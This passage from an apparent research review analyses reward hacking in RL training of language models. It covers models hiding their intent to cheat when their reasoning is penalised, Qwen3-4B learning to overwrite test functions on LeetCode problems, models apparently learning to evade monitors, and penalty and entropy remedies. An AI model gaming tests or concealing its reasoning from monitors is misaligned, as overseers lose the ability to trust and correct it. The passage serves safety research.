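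Google also examined a comparable run in which it hid the model's thoughts, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the rise in hacking, which could have happened because the model was still learning what earned reward.

Baker and colleagues had described the same danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), that penalising a model for writing about its intention to cheat could teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating. Xu interprets such results as the model jumping to another policy after developers patch a reward. The table shows that concealment can also spread gradually, as training reinforces the silent exploits the model already produces.

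Rewards for good reasoning carry some of the same risk. A judge that lowers the score of every solution with an obvious gap encourages the model to close the gap, but also to disguise it. However, a reader can check from the text whether a proof is valid, but may not be able to tell whether the model left out its reasons for choosing a shortcut.

### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

A penalty can instead target the exploit itself. *Steering RL Training* compared penalizing flagged responses with discarding them so that they don't affect the update. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt named the function that would test the model's program, and the model could pass by writing its own version of that function.

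Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of responses. It usually discovered the exploit within 80 to 100 training steps and ended up using it in 79% of responses. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway.

When the monitor made no mistakes, penalising exploits reduced their rate to about 0%, and discarding them reduced it to 0.9%. The models also ended up better at programming than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

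The small difference between 0% and 0.9% arose because a penalty lowers the probability of exploits and similar behaviour, whereas discarding exploits only avoids raising it. The monitor flagged only responses that failed the real tests, so correct programs that also replaced the test function stayed in training and earned full reward. Replacing the function therefore became more common along with the correct answers, and discarding the flagged responses did nothing to counter this.

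Penalties also worked better than discarding flagged responses when monitors were imperfect, but they reduced coding ability slightly more at the same level of accuracy. GRPO applies a penalty to every token in a response, so when a monitor wrongly flags a good program, the update discourages the good parts too, whereas discarding the program only wastes it. If the monitor flags too many responses, however, the few exploits it misses make up a large part of the remaining data, and exploits can become the model's main behavior within a few training steps.

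A penalty can also be too small. Suppose the exploit always passes, honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, and the monitor misclassifies 10% of each. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, an exploit earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so training would still favour the exploit. Honest attempts earn more only if the penalty exceeds about 1.19 times the reward. In one of the experiments, a run with a 90% accurate monitor failed in this way.

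A monitor's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it will prevent exploits. A probe that read the model's internal activations was right about 80% of the time during training, and penalties based on it kept exploits at 0% in all three runs. Penalties based on the artificial monitor with 90% accuracy left exploits at 15% on average, because one of the three runs learned the exploit. A judge model was right only about half the time but caught about 85% to 95% of exploits. Penalties based on it still gave some protection but considerably reduced coding ability. When the responses it flagged were discarded instead, two of the three runs learned the exploit.

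The model also showed signs of learning to get past the monitors. In the runs where exploits took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one run, responses became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. The researchers consider the evidence suggestive, since few runs failed.

They turned off the model's separate reasoning phase, so their results apply to penalties on programs, not on a chain of thought. In Google's run, discarding responses whose reasoning mentions an exploit would not remove the problem, because exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention would still earn full reward and the training update would make them more common.

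### Making the policy less sensitive to small changes

The remedies so far try to make the reward match what the designer wants. Entropy regularisation leaves the reward incomplete but makes the policy respond more smoothly to it, by adding a bonus for spreading probability over many tokens. Let h be the weight of the bonus. Xu proves that when the reward changes, the probabilities of the next token change by no more than

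change in reward / (2h × (1 − discount factor))

in total variation distance, the same measure that Xu used for the jumps. The discount factor enters through the same limit on Q-values as before. With the entropy bonus, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(Q-value / h), and a change in the Q-values can move those probabilities by at most half the largest change divided by h.

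The guarantee is often too weak to be useful. For example, with h at 0.01, a discount factor of 0.999 and a change of 0.0001 in the reward, the limit on total variation distance is 5, but that distance can never exceed 1.

The limit is so high partly because it allows the reward for every token to change. If only the reward at the end of the response changes, and there is no discounting, no Q-value changes by more than 0.0001, and the same argument gives a limit of 0.0001 / (2 × 0.01), or 0.005. Entropy regularisation can therefore give real stability for an answer-only reward even where Xu's general formula doesn't guarantee any.

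That stability also makes small corrections less effective. With h at 0.01, a bonus of 0.001 for sound reasoning makes each sound response only about 10% more likely relative to a slack one. Without the entropy bonus, the same 0.001 would be enough to make the policy choose only sound responses, by Proposition 3.2. Developers who smooth the policy therefore need a larger bonus for every behaviour they want to add. Xu also notes that spreading probability gives up some reward and can make a model's output less decisive.

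A stable policy can still produce unsound reasoning, because the entropy bonus makes all correct responses equally likely at the optimum. Almost all 1,000-token strings that end in the right answer are gibberish up to that point. A model at this optimum would therefore nearly always write nonsense followed by the right answer, and small changes to the reward would hardly affect its behavior.

Real training stops far short of this, because it starts from a model that writes fluent text and makes a limited number of updates. A KL penalty also prevents it, since the reference model gives gibberish almost no probability.
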